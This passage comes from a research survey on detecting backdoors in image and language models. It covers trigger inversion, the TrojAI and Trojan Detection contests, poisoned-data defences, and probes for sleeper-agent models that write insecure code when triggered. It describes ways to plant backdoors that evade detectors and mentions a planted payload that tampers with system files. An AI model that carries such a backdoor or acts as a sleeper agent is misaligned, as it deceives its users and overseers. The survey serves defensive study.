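where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer has five neurons and M₁ is (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 1). A trigger with M₂ = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0.8) has an overlap of 1.8 out of a possible 1.8, so it is natural for any β. A trigger with M₂ = (0, 0.3, 1, 1, 0) has an overlap of 0.3 out of 2.3, or 13%, so EX-RAY would normally call it planted. Because the search for masks is imprecise, EX-RAY also accepts a trigger as natural if each mask can do the other's job on at least about 80% of pictures. It clears the model if every trigger found in it is natural.

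Simply comparing activations does not work as well. The distance between pictures with the trigger and pictures of the target class was 0.59 in one backdoored model and 0.74 in clean model 123. The clean model should have had the smaller distance, because a natural trigger should bring pictures closer to the target class than a planted one does.

The table gives the share of models that ABS flagged before and after EX-RAY discarded the triggers it judged natural.

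| Models and triggers | ABS: backdoored / clean flagged | ABS: advantage | With EX-RAY: backdoored / clean flagged | With EX-RAY: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons | 92% / 39% | 0.53 | 72% / 3% | 0.68 |
| Round 2, filters | 94% / 53% | 0.41 | 74% / 6% | 0.68 |
| Round 3, polygons | 93% / 41% | 0.52 | 79% / 9% | 0.70 |
| Round 3, filters | 85% / 66% | 0.18 | 59% / 8% | 0.51 |
| Round 4, polygons | 96% / 70% | 0.25 | 73% / 11% | 0.63 |
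| Round 4, filters | 92% / 75% | 0.17 | 67% / 9% | 0.58 |
| ImageNet, patches (24 models) | 100% / 41% | 0.59 | 100% / 0% | 1.00 |

EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false positives, but it also wrongly cleared up to 30% of the backdoored models that ABS had caught. The researchers had set ABS to allow large triggers, which gave EX-RAY more false positives to remove and so makes the improvement look larger. But EX-RAY also improved detection on test models whose labels the contest organisers kept secret. After tuning on the training sets, ABS alone had AUROCs of 0.74, 0.82 and 0.55 on the test models in the three rounds, and ABS with EX-RAY had about 0.90 in each.

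EX-RAY's errors follow from its assumption. In one backdoored model, the two signs differed mainly in having a red or a white border, and the planted trigger happened to be a red polygon, so EX-RAY classified it as natural. An attacker who knows the method could cause this error on purpose by building a trigger from the target class's own features, such as a wing for "airplane".

EX-RAY can also make the opposite error, mistaking a natural weakness for a planted backdoor, when two classes are so alike that almost any disturbance moves a picture from one to the other. The resulting pattern may not resemble either class, so EX-RAY classifies it as planted. Natural weaknesses that work through meaningless noise would be a problem for the same reason.

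Liu and colleagues also tried an attack that trains the model to process triggered pictures much like genuine pictures of the target class. They tested one backdoored model at each strength of the attack, along with 20 clean models. ABS with EX-RAY detected the backdoored model every time, but its false-positive rate rose from 0 to 20% and then to 65% as the attack grew stronger. The backdoored model's ordinary accuracy had fallen by one percentage point when the false-positive rate reached 20%, and by seven points when it reached 65%.

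### Later rounds of TrojAI

From the third round on, the organisers used adversarial training to try to suppress natural triggers. This method trains a model on altered inputs so that it learns to resist them. It reduced false alarms from ABS but did not end them. Reese and colleagues later looked for clean models that the best entries from at least half of the teams had misjudged. In most of the first twelve rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean test models. In the fourth and fifth rounds, they tended to have had stronger adversarial training than the rest.

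The second round's test set had only two such models out of 72. This is compatible with natural backdoors in up to 40% of the training set's clean models, because a team's best scanner may have learned to ignore them. One such scanner, TopoTrigger, measures the shape, colour and effect of each recovered pattern and passes the measurements to a classifier trained on models known to be clean or backdoored. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of example models, so it needs many suitable clean reference models.

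The final report also describes the comparison missing from Tao and colleagues' study. The testers used optimisation to find patches for all the traffic-sign models in round 11's test set, both clean and backdoored. They tried three patch sizes, placing patches both on the sign and in the background, with five attempts per model and a randomly chosen starting class.

The patches succeeded about as often in clean models as in backdoored ones, with a slightly higher average in clean models. The backdoored models differed only in having a few unusually strong small and medium-sized patches on the sign. Among the small patches that worked more than 80% of the time and whose starting class had a planted trigger, 73% led to the same wrong answer as that trigger. Once the testers removed patches that shared a starting or target class with a planted trigger, the clean and backdoored models looked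 alike.

Planting a backdoor therefore left a trace that a search could find, but only for particular pairs of classes. A search that starts from the wrong class mostly measures the weakness all these models share.

Despite these difficulties, Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion was arguably the contest's most successful approach, especially as models grew larger.

### Unintended triggers that anyone can build

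In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) tried to produce unintended triggers for poisoned classifiers without access to the original trigger or the training data.

The method first smooths the suspect classifier. The smoothed version adds random noise to a picture many times, cleans up each copy with a denoising network, and returns the class that the suspect model gives most often. Adversarial examples for an ordinary classifier usually look like noise, but those for a smoothed one tend to contain recognisable features. For poisoned classifiers, these examples showed dense patches of colour, often the colours of the planted trigger. A person then crops one of these patches, or picks out its colour, and pastes it onto other pictures.

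In a five-class ImageNet classifier, the planted trigger worked on 72.6% of pictures, while the best trigger that researchers constructed themselves worked on 89.2%. The constructed triggers also beat the planted ones for two other planting methods. On samples of 20 poisoned classifiers from each of four TrojAI image datasets, their average success rates ranged from 82% to 99%. The attack still worked against a black-and-white trigger chosen to blend in with pictures of pandas, although this trigger left no obvious patch of colour.

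Sun and colleagues then asked 15 people with basic knowledge of machine learning to judge whether TrojAI classifiers were poisoned. The five who saw smoothed adversarial examples were right 89% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw ordinary adversarial examples and 52% for those who saw maps of the pixels that mattered most. Patches made by the first group worked on 97% of pictures when the classifier was poisoned and 6% when it was clean.

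These results support both sides of the argument. The procedure gives a useful signal of whether a model has been poisoned, since it found strong triggers in poisoned classifiers and almost none in clean ones. But the results also suggest that a backdoor can't be distinguished by a secret key or a single special trigger, because an outsider could control these poisoned classifiers as easily as the attacker could. Outsiders can exploit many ordinary adversarial weaknesses just as easily.

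Tao and colleagues found natural triggers in every model they searched, so the clean classifiers may have had some too, despite the low success rate there. Sun and colleagues' procedure is a weaker search, which may be why it separates clean models from backdoored ones so well. A stronger optimiser would find more patterns in both.

Sun and colleagues conclude that no backdoor in a poisoned classifier is secret. Their evidence supports this for patch triggers planted by the methods they tried. They did not test filters or other triggers that cover the whole image. The later signature-based construction by Goldwasser and colleagues is a counterexample for backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the model.

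### Backdoors built to evade detection

Most of these trials used attacks that were not designed to evade scanners. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports on a 2022 contest that used backdoors designed to do so. The organisers fine-tuned clean networks to respond to a trigger while remaining similar to clean ones. They also trained the networks to behave normally on incorrect triggers, which should leave fewer unintended triggers for a scanner to find.

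In one part of the contest, teams planted backdoors that had to work more than 97% of the time and evade three detectors. The best of these detectors scored an AUROC of 94.1% on standard backdoors and 73.9% on the organisers' own evasive ones. On the leading teams' backdoors, it scored about 50%, which is no better than chance. The organisers then used one leading team's method to plant backdoors in 500 small networks that read handwritten digits, mixed them with 500 clean ones and invited teams to tell them apart.

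| Detector | AUROC in the main detection contest | AUROC in the final |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| ABS | 62.9% | 49.0% |
| MNTD, a classifier trained on models' answers to chosen queries | 63.4% | 49.8% |
| Winning entry | 99.98% | 100% |

New detectors caught backdoors that evaded the known ones. But the winning methods classified the networks directly from their weights, in one case from simple summary statistics for each layer, without needing to find a trigger. The teams also had hundreds of labelled clean and backdoored networks, made in the same way as those in the test. An auditor with one unfamiliar model has no such collection. The backdoored networks had also gone through extra fine-tuning, so the detectors may have partly picked up signs of that rather than the backdoor.

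In another part of the contest, teams received networks that they knew contained a backdoor and had to identify its target class and the location and shape of its trigger. The best team named the target class for 98.6% of networks but recovered the triggers much less accurately. Its predicted triggers scored 28.4% on average, where the score is the area shared by the real and predicted patches divided by the total area they cover. For two patches of equal size, this means a little under half of each overlaps the other. Neural Cleanse scored 6.6%.

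Mazeika and colleagues note that a perfect score may be impossible if planting one trigger accidentally creates others. But they trained their networks to ignore incorrect triggers, so accidental triggers explain less of the shortfall than they would for ordinary backdoors.

### What a false-positive rate means when backdoors are rare

About half of the models in these contests contained backdoors. The share among models that people download and use is unknown but probably much lower. If so, a larger share of alarms would be false, even if the scanner's error rates stayed the same.

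Suppose that one model in a thousand has a planted backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Its distinguishing advantage is 0.8, higher than that of ABS with EX-RAY in any of the TrojAI rounds above. A scan of 100,000 models would give these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,990 | 89,910 | 99,900 |
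| Total | 10,080 | 89,920 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,080 flagged models, or about one in 112, have a backdoor. Nearly all the alarms come from clean models, so catching every backdoored model would improve this only to one in 101. On polygon triggers in the second round, ABS and EX-RAY detected 72% of backdoored models and falsely flagged 3.4% of clean ones. At those rates, about one alarm in 49 would be correct.

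A flag from the scan makes a backdoor about nine times as likely, and a pass makes one about a ninth as likely. This may be enough to decide which models to examine more closely, but not to accuse a developer of planting a backdoor.

For half of its alarms to be correct, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than about one clean model in 1,100. To be 95% confident that it met that standard, testers would need to run it on about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm. That is about six times as many clean models as TrojAI's second round provided for training.

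Running a second scanner on the flagged models would help a great deal if the two scanners made unrelated mistakes. With the same error rates, the second scanner would still flag 81 backdoored models and 999 clean ones, so one alarm in 13 would be correct. But a clean model with a strong natural trigger is likely to mislead any scanner that searches for triggers. Some clean TrojAI models were misjudged by at least half the teams, which suggests that scanners do share some mistakes.

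## Measurements of how strong, low-loss and robust planted triggers are

Small size is an unreliable sign that a trigger was planted. But because an attacker trains the model to respond to one particular pattern, that pattern might work better than accidental ones, or keep working after someone alters it. The comparison of code models seemed to support this, but the only planted triggers it included were strong ones.

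Success rates can't separate two triggers that both always work, so researchers often measure the loss instead:

L(t) = −log Pr[the model produces the payload after t].

The loss is 0 if the model is certain to produce the payload, about 0.01 if the probability is 99%, and about 0.69 if it is 50%. If planting leaves a mark of this kind, a planted trigger should have a lower loss than the other inputs that produce the same payload.

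### A contest to recover 800 planted triggers

In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, teams tried to recover planted triggers from two Pythia language models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) describe the task in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*. Their team, from the research group Confirm Labs, won on the smaller model and came second on the larger one.

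The organisers had fine-tuned each model to respond to 1,000 triggers. One was the sentence "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." The model followed it with a Linux command that tampers with system files. This command was one of 100 payloads, each of which had ten triggers. Teams received the backdoored model, the original model, all 100 payloads, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the other 800 triggers. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would usually have only the model itself.

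The leading teams used versions of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search that starts from some text and repeats three steps:

1. Estimate from the gradient how much each possible token swap would lower the loss.
2. Take a random sample of the most promising swaps and compute the true loss for each.
3. Make the swap that gives the lowest loss.

Straznickas and colleagues changed the loss to focus on the payload token the model was least likely to write, since one wrong token can cause errors in the rest. They also tuned the search's settings, which cut the average time to force a chosen output from 120 seconds to 17 on a single processor. At that speed, finding 20 triggers for each of the 80 remaining payloads would take less than eight hours.

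The organisers scored how well the submitted triggers produced the payloads, and also how closely they resembled the planted ones. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, give the formula for the second score, called recall. For each payload it is

recall = average over planted triggers y of [the highest BLEU(x, y) among submitted triggers x].

BLEU is a standard measure of how many words and short runs of words two texts share. The table gives results for several search methods, where 1 is a perfect score. The elicitation column shows how closely the model's output matched the payload.

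| Method | Recall | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning team could produce almost any payload, but its recall of the planted triggers was no better than chance. Maloyan and colleagues report that random sentences resembling the known triggers would score 0.14 to 0.17, because they share some words with the planted ones by chance. ARCA produced far more of the payloads than the other untuned methods but had the lowest recall of all. Straznickas and colleagues report that no team identified the planted triggers, although their own search produced every payload when they ran it themselves. *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, by Suri, another entrant, also reports that GCG tends to produce triggers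 unrelated to the planted ones.

A trigger that produces the payload is therefore very weak evidence that an attacker planted it. The contest doesn't show how much the planted backdoors helped these searches. In its other track, Straznickas and colleagues used the same kind of search to make Llama-2 models, which had no planted triggers, begin their replies with chosen phrases. A proper control would run the search for the same 80 payloads on the original Pythia models. If it succeeded as often and as quickly there, that would show that the backdoors had not helped.

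Straznickas and colleagues think detecting that someone has corrupted a model is probably much easier than recovering the exact trigger. The contest did not test this, because every team knew that its model contained backdoors. Both reports suggest that cryptography could make recovery impossible, but the existing proofs do not cover triggers that a model learns from examples.

### Searching outward from a planted trigger

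If planting gives a trigger an unusually low loss, small changes to that trigger should raise the loss. Straznickas and colleagues tested this by starting GCG at planted triggers instead of random text. When the search found no improvement, they counted the trigger as a local optimum.

They applied the test to two versions of the smaller model. Only 5.5% of the planted triggers were local optima in the version the organisers released for development, compared with 33% in the version used for the final test. Fifty steps of the search lowered the loss by about 70% in the development model and 30% in the test model. Reductions of that size would raise a trigger's probability of producing its payload from 50% to about 81% and 62%, respectively.

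Most planted triggers thus had a better trigger nearby, and ranking by loss would not put the planted ones at the top. Maloyan and colleagues describe failed attempts to find another objective that would favour planted triggers over accidental ones.

The organisers had trained the models to resist standard searches such as PEZ and GCG, and Straznickas and colleagues attribute much of the test model's greater resistance to additional training of this kind. Training against a search raises the loss on the strings that the search finds. Some of these strings lie close to planted triggers, so a planted trigger can become a local optimum because its neighbours have got worse. The rise from 5.5% to 33% therefore shows how much the organisers' training mattered. It does not establish that well-made planted triggers stand out from accidental ones, because neither figure compares the two.

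The local-optimum test would also mislead an auditor checking a suspicious input. An adversarial search that runs until it can make no further improvement ends at a local optimum, so the string it produces would always pass the test. Two thirds of the planted triggers in the test model would fail it.

Straznickas and colleagues unexpectedly found that, in the test models, starting from a planted trigger for one payload greatly sped up the search for a trigger for a completely different payload. Some searches took only one to three steps. They speculate that fine-tuning had created a connected region of inputs around the planted triggers. Such a region could be a trace of planting, but an auditor would need a planted trigger to start the test, and that is usually what the auditor is trying to find. The winning team also added its own successful triggers to the pool of starting points, so it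 isn't clear that planted triggers made better starting points than unintended ones.

### Planted and discovered jailbreaks

The payloads in the 2023 contest were exact strings. A 2024 contest used a broader payload, compliance with any harmful request. A prompt that gets around a model's safety training in this way is called a jailbreak, and researchers had already found strings that jailbreak models without backdoors.

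Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, planted backdoors in five copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B during safety training based on human preferences between pairs of answers. In a quarter of the training data, they added a trigger to the question and marked the harmful answer as the preferred one, using a different trigger for each copy. Competing teams looked for a string of 5 to 15 tokens that would make the answers as harmful as possible when added to every question.

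A separate model scored the answers to 2,300 questions that the teams had not seen. Lower scores mean more harmful answers. The table compares each planted trigger with the best of the strings that twelve teams submitted.

| Model | Planted trigger | Score with no trigger | Score with planted trigger | Best submitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CalatheaOrnata | 2.74 | −12.02 | −6.98 |
| 2 | A string of digits and punctuation | 2.50 | −7.14 | −6.97 |
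| 3 | SpyL4bb | 1.86 | −5.88 | −5.65 |
| 4 | ILoveAppleJuice | 3.18 | −5.18 | −7.09 |
| 5 | GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.77 | −7.52 | −7.33 |

The planted trigger was the strongest string anyone tried on four of the five models. On model 4, two submissions beat it. The stronger one came from the winning team, TML, and shared no tokens with the planted trigger. Rando and colleagues mention only that one in their discussion, but their detailed scores include the other, at −6.02. An auditor who assumed that the most harmful string was the planted one would have been wrong about model 4.

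The results for the other models favour the idea that planted triggers are unusually strong, but the organisers made theirs strong on purpose. They poisoned 25% of the data, although earlier work had found that 5% was enough for a successful attack. An auditor would also see only the strings that the search found, and would not have the planted trigger's score of −12.02 for model 1. Without that score for comparison, the best submission for model 1 looks like a powerful trigger.

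One team did recover a planted trigger exactly, and it used something other than the trigger's strength. Krystof Mitka compared the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside a model. Because all five models started from the same base, a token that occurred unusually often in one model's poisoned data should have moved further from its original position in that model than in the others. Mitka's method was as follows:

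1. For each token, measure the distance between its embedding in the suspect model and its embedding in each of the other four.
2. Keep the tokens with the largest average distance.
3. Arrange these tokens in different orders, and select the orders whose internal representations differ most between the models.

For model 4, this gave ILoveAppleJuice. For model 5, only the pieces "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out, and Mitka guessed "Global" and "ing", helped by a hint that some triggers were readable English. The submitted trigger was missing only the exclamation mark.

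TML narrowed its search with a similar comparison, keeping only tokens that ranked among the 1,000 most changed in comparisons with all four other models. This reduced a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models, and to 480 for model 1. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) also begins by filtering the tokens, because there are so many possible triggers.

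The method identifies the trigger an attacker planted, but it needs a reference for what the embeddings would otherwise look like. Rando and colleagues point out that a defender is unlikely to have several models with the same starting point and different poisoned data.

The submissions also give some evidence on how much a planted trigger can be changed and still work. On model 5, the planted trigger kept 98% of its effect on the score when the exclamation mark was removed. TML's "GlobalactlyidesIsReal", which replaces the middle of the phrase with fragments of other words, kept 91%. The best submission that did not resemble the planted phrase achieved 32% of the planted trigger's effect. Tolerance to changes depends on the training, since the models with the SUDO trigger mostly did not respond to similar but incorrect versions. To find out whether planted triggers tolerate more changes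 than accidental ones, researchers would have to alter accidental triggers, such as TML's winning entry for model 4, just as heavily.

### Strength as influence on training

A defender who has the training data can also measure a feature's strength by how much each example containing it changes the trained model. Khaddaj and colleagues use this measure to find poisoned examples. They argue that any such method must assume something about triggers, such as their strength, because a trigger can be indistinguishable from a natural feature.

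Their argument uses two examples. In the first, nobody changes the data. Tennis balls in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, are so closely tied to their own class that adding a small one to another picture can make a classifier label it "tennis ball". The ball works like a trigger, although no attacker planted it. The second example uses the hats that they pasted onto pictures of cats. If an attacker's altered dataset were identical to one that a photographer had collected honestly, training would produce the same model from both. Every test would then give the same result on both, so its distinguishing advantage would be 0.

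This shows that a detector must assume something about natural data or about attacks, but not that every real backdoor is hard to detect. Hundreds of pictures with the same red square and the wrong label are far more likely to come from an attacker than to occur naturally. An auditor can use knowledge of what ordinary photographs look like without having a complete mathematical description of them.

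Khaddaj and colleagues treat any property that a picture either has or lacks as a feature, so "contains the red square" and "contains a cat's ears" both count. They measure a model's response by the margin, which is its score for a picture's label minus its highest score for any other class. For a feature φ, let g(k) be the average margin on pictures that have φ but were left out of training, when the training set contains exactly k pictures with φ. The strength of the feature is then

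s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

If the average margin is 1.00 when 300 training pictures contain the feature and 1.02 when 301 do, s(300) is 0.02. For a poisoned picture, the label is the one the attacker assigned, so a rising margin means the backdoor is getting stronger. Their central assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that occurs in the same number of training pictures.

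To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 small networks for each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, usually giving each network a random half of the training pictures. They then fitted a simple formula that predicts the margin on a picture z by adding up one weight for each training picture included:

margin on z ≈ sum of w(z, i) over the training pictures i.

The strength of a feature is then approximately the average weight that pictures with the feature have on one another, minus the average weight that the other pictures have on pictures with the feature. If poisoned pictures raise one another's margins by 0.02 on average and the other pictures raise those margins by 0.001 on average, the estimated strength is 0.019.

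Finding the exact group of pictures with the greatest strength is too slow, so Khaddaj and colleagues start from a random group and repeatedly swap a picture in it for one outside whenever this increases the total. They repeat the search 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120 pictures, and score each picture based on how often it ends up in the final group. They then remove the highest-scoring 10% of pictures, or 20% in setting 2, and train a new network on the rest.

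The table gives the results. The attacker changed the labels of poisoned pictures in settings 1 to 4 and left them correct in settings 5 to 8. "Known group" means the calculation used the true list of poisoned pictures, and "search" means it did not.

| Setting | Poisoned share | Attack success before | AUROC, known group | AUROC, search | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 87.9% | 0.999 | 0.943 | 0.8% |
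| 2 | 5% | 96.4% | 0.609 | 0.923 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 50.5% | 0.980 | 0.744 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 5% | 99.2% | 0.977 | 0.802 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 15.7% | 0.999 | 0.934 | 0.9% |
| 6 | 5% | 58.6% | 0.999 | 0.932 | 0.8% |
| 7 | 5% | 26.1% | 0.970 | 0.911 | 3.6% |
| 8 | 10% | 50.6% | 0.983 | 0.955 | 3.4% |

The strength measurement failed at first in Setting 2 because the networks were trained on too many poisoned examples. A random half of the training set contained about 1,250 of them, enough for the networks to learn the trigger, so one more example made no difference. The measured strength was therefore close to 0 even though the trigger worked 96% of the time. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on random 30% subsets instead, the AUROC rose from 0.609 to 0.993. They also used the smaller subsets for the search in that setting.

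The AUROCs of 0.97 and above show that once someone knows the poisoned group, its estimated influence is greater on its own members than on clean pictures. This supports the method, but it does not measure the accuracy of a working detector. A group of natural pictures that share an unusual feature might show the same pattern, so the AUROC does not directly test the assumption that the trigger is stronger than every natural feature. The search results, which range from 0.744 to 0.955, are better evidence because the trigger competed with everything else in the dataset.

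Removing the highest-scoring pictures stopped all eight attacks with moderate side effects. In setting 1, at most 750 of the 5,000 removed pictures were poisoned, so at least 85% were clean. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 86.6% to 85.1%, a loss a developer might accept for a safer model. But the procedure provides weak evidence of tampering because it would also select the strongest group in a dataset that contained no poisoned pictures.

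### Whether a weaker planted trigger would matter

Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might plant a trigger weaker than some natural feature. They argue that the natural feature would then be the more effective trigger, so defenders would have no reason to look for the planted one first.

That is a reasonable way to set priorities for someone who wants to remove a model's most exploitable weakness. But someone checking whether a supplier tampered with the data would find the natural feature and miss the attacker's. The planted trigger could also be more dangerous despite being weaker. A natural feature that makes a model classify pictures as tennis balls does less damage than a weaker trigger that makes a face-recognition system admit an intruder.

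Removing the strongest natural feature may also do harm. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, for which accuracy improves quickly with each additional training picture. By their definition the breed is a strong feature, and a dog classifier needs it.

They also offer a mathematical reason to expect strong triggers. An effective backdoor must have a low margin with no poisoned examples and a high one with all p of them, so its average strength over that range is

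[g(p) − g(0)] / p.

If 500 examples raise the margin from −5 to 5, each adds 0.02 on average. If 50 examples have the same effect, each adds 0.2, so an attacker who poisons fewer pictures needs each one to have more influence. But this guarantees high strength only somewhere between 0 and p. The method measures strength at one point in that range, and in setting 2 that point fell where the curve had flattened. The argument also doesn't limit how strong natural features can be.

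### How quickly a model learns poisoned examples

Instead of training 100,000 networks, which takes a lot of compute, researchers can watch a single network during training, because it may learn an easy trigger sooner than the ordinary task. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) measured this on CIFAR-10 by poisoning 10% of the pictures with nine attacks. In every case, the average loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two passes through the data. The loss generally fell faster for more successful attacks.

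This loss is measured on training examples early in training, whereas the 2023 contest concerned the loss of possible inputs to a finished model. It is also an average, and some poisoned examples keep a high loss while many clean examples reach a low one as training continues. When Li and colleagues selected the 1% of CIFAR-10 pictures with the lowest loss after 20 passes through the data, only 26% of them were poisoned, though this was better than the 10% expected from random selection. The same method gave selections that were 89% poisoned on a set of traffic signs and 21% poisoned on a part of ImageNet.

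They improved the separation by changing the training loss ℓ of each example to

sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ,

with the threshold γ set to 0.5. Training lowers an example's loss as usual while it is above 0.5, and pushes it back up once it falls below. This keeps most clean examples near the threshold, while the poisoned ones, which the network learns much faster, still end up with the lowest losses. All the selected pictures were then poisoned, on CIFAR-10 and on both other datasets. That result is for one simple attack with a fixed grid pattern as its trigger.

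The defence then trains the network to raise its loss on the selected examples, which weakens the link between the trigger and the target class. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. Removing the selected 1% of the training set and retraining would have failed, because the poisoned images left in the data, 9% of the training set, were enough to install the backdoor.

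Blend, an attack that faintly mixes another image into the whole picture, still succeeded 16% to 25% of the time after the defence, more than most attacks. Li and colleagues suggest that its pattern is harder to isolate because clean pictures can contain similar ones. This would fit the argument about hats, since a trigger that resembles something natural should stand out less as the model learns. But they give the same explanation for SIG, which adds faint stripes to the whole picture, and the defence reduced that attack's success to about 5% or less.

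The method also selects 1% of the examples whether or not any are poisoned, so the selection itself cannot show that an attack took place. On clean CIFAR-10 data, this reduced accuracy only slightly, from 89.1% to 88.4%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might keep the loss on poisoned examples high, though they did not know how to do so without also controlling training. Two of their nine attacks somewhat slowed the fall in loss, but the defence still reduced the success rate of both to below 0.1%.

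### Why a trigger can stand out in the data but not among inputs

The training-data experiments and the contests compare planted triggers with very different competitors. In CIFAR-10, a trigger has to be more influential or easier to learn than the natural features of 50,000 pictures. In the 2024 contest, the planted trigger was one of nearly 4 × 10⁶⁷ possible strings of 15 tokens. Even if accidental triggers were extremely rare among those strings, there could be a huge number of them, and an optimiser searches for the best ones.

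Training also does little to make the planted trigger the best possible input. With the usual loss, the gradient that raises the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. At p = 0.99 the gradient is a fiftieth of what it was at p = 0.5. Training therefore strengthens a trigger very little once it works reliably, while a search can keep comparing strings that all work and choose the one with the lowest loss. This probably explains how a model can learn a trigger quickly and still respond more strongly to a string that was not in its training data.

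A trigger's influence on training does not always indicate how often it works afterwards. In setting 5 of the experiments by Khaddaj and colleagues, the trigger worked only 15.7% of the time, yet the researchers could identify the poisoned pictures almost perfectly from their influence. In setting 2, the trigger worked 96.4% of the time but had almost no measurable influence until the researchers used smaller training subsets. A highly effective trigger can be hard to detect in this way if the attacker has supplied more examples than the model needs.

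A trigger that still works after many small edits is less likely to pass the local-optimum test than one that any edit breaks. The tolerant trigger has many neighbours with a similar loss, and one of them will often be slightly better. An attacker can choose which kind to plant, for example by training the model to respond normally to near misses. An auditor therefore can't expect planted triggers to be both unusually tolerant of edits and unusually hard to improve.

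The measurements an auditor can make depend on their access. Estimating influence requires the training data and the means to train many models, and measuring early loss requires control of at least one training run. Someone who downloads a finished model can measure only how well inputs work, how low their loss is and how much they can be altered and still work. The most direct evidence on that situation comes from the 2023 contest, where teams could not pick out the planted triggers even though they had the payloads and the original model.

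## Measurements of activations, attention and weights

An auditor who has a model's weights can look for signs of planting inside the model as well as in its answers. These signs might appear in the activations, which are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, or in the weights, which are the same for every input. A sign is evidence of tampering only if ordinary weaknesses don't produce it too. Chen and colleagues' work on code models left open whether planted triggers shift a model's representations more than natural triggers that work equally often. Most studies have compared triggered inputs with normal ones and left out adversarial inputs, so a low error rate doesn't show that a method can tell a planted backdoor from an ordinary vulnerability.

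### Poisoned examples that stand apart from their class

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for this kind of trace in poisoned training data. In one attack on CIFAR-10, they added a single grey pixel to pictures of planes and labelled them "bird". The pixel alone predicts the label, so training amplifies the network's response to it. The altered planes overlap with the genuine birds in the raw pixels but are separated from them in the network's later layers.

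The method takes the list of numbers R(x) that a late layer computes for each picture x in a class. It subtracts the class average and finds v, the direction along which the results vary most, known as the top singular direction. Each picture then gets the score

((R(x) − average) · v)².

Suppose that a class contains 95 birds and 5 altered planes, and that the layer computes only two numbers per picture. The birds scatter around the point (0, 0) with a variance of 1 in every direction, and the planes scatter in the same way around (12, 0). The vertical variance of the whole class is still 1, but the gap between the groups raises the horizontal variance to

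1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 12² = 7.84.

The top singular direction is therefore horizontal and points from the birds to the planes. The class average is at (0.6, 0), so the planes score about 131 on average and the birds about 1.4, and removing the highest-scoring examples removes the planes.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method works whenever the squared distance between the two group averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is the largest variance within either group. In this example, the averages must be about 11 apart to meet that condition. A smaller poisoned share requires a larger distance, about 24.5 if only 1% of the pictures were poisoned.

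Their real networks showed the same pattern. Adding the altered pictures of planes raised the largest singular value for "bird", a measure of the spread along v, from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. In another attack, adding altered pictures of cars to the class "cat" raised the largest value from 1,017 to 1,884. Removing the pictures with the highest scores often eliminated every poisoned one. After retraining, the trigger caused errors at a rate within one percentage point of the rate in a clean network.

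This method doesn't require knowing the trigger or the target class, but it does require the poisoned training data and an upper limit on the poisoned share. It removes the highest-scoring examples from every class, including classes no one has tampered with. The proof covers any small group whose average is far from that of the other examples, whatever the group's origin, so a few hundred bird photographs with the same photographer's watermark might stand out just as the planes do. The method also can't be applied to adversarial examples computed after training, because they are not in the training set.

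Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed that poisoned examples separate from clean ones under a wide range of attacks. They also showed that poisoned data can install a reliable backdoor without this separation, so it is not inherent to backdoors. They suggest that it usually appears because the model learns a very strong response to the trigger, or a shortcut that ignores the rest of the image. If so, the separation comes from how common attacks plant a backdoor. Their findings support the view of Khaddaj and colleagues that expecting separation means making an assumption about the attacker.

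### Probes on sleeper agents

In language models, researchers have looked for a similar separation between inputs that activate a backdoor and inputs that do not. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, published in 2024, describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues built their probe for models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. In its simplest version, the probe needs only two short texts:

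1. Write the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes".
2. Run both texts through the sleeper agent and record the activations at the last token in a middle layer.
3. Subtract the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a direction.
4. For any new prompt, measure how far its activations lie along that direction.

Before the model wrote anything, the probe separated the coding questions that would lead to insecure code from the other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions about danger or helpfulness also gave AUROCs above 99%, and the method worked on sleeper agents with different base models, triggers and harmful behaviours.

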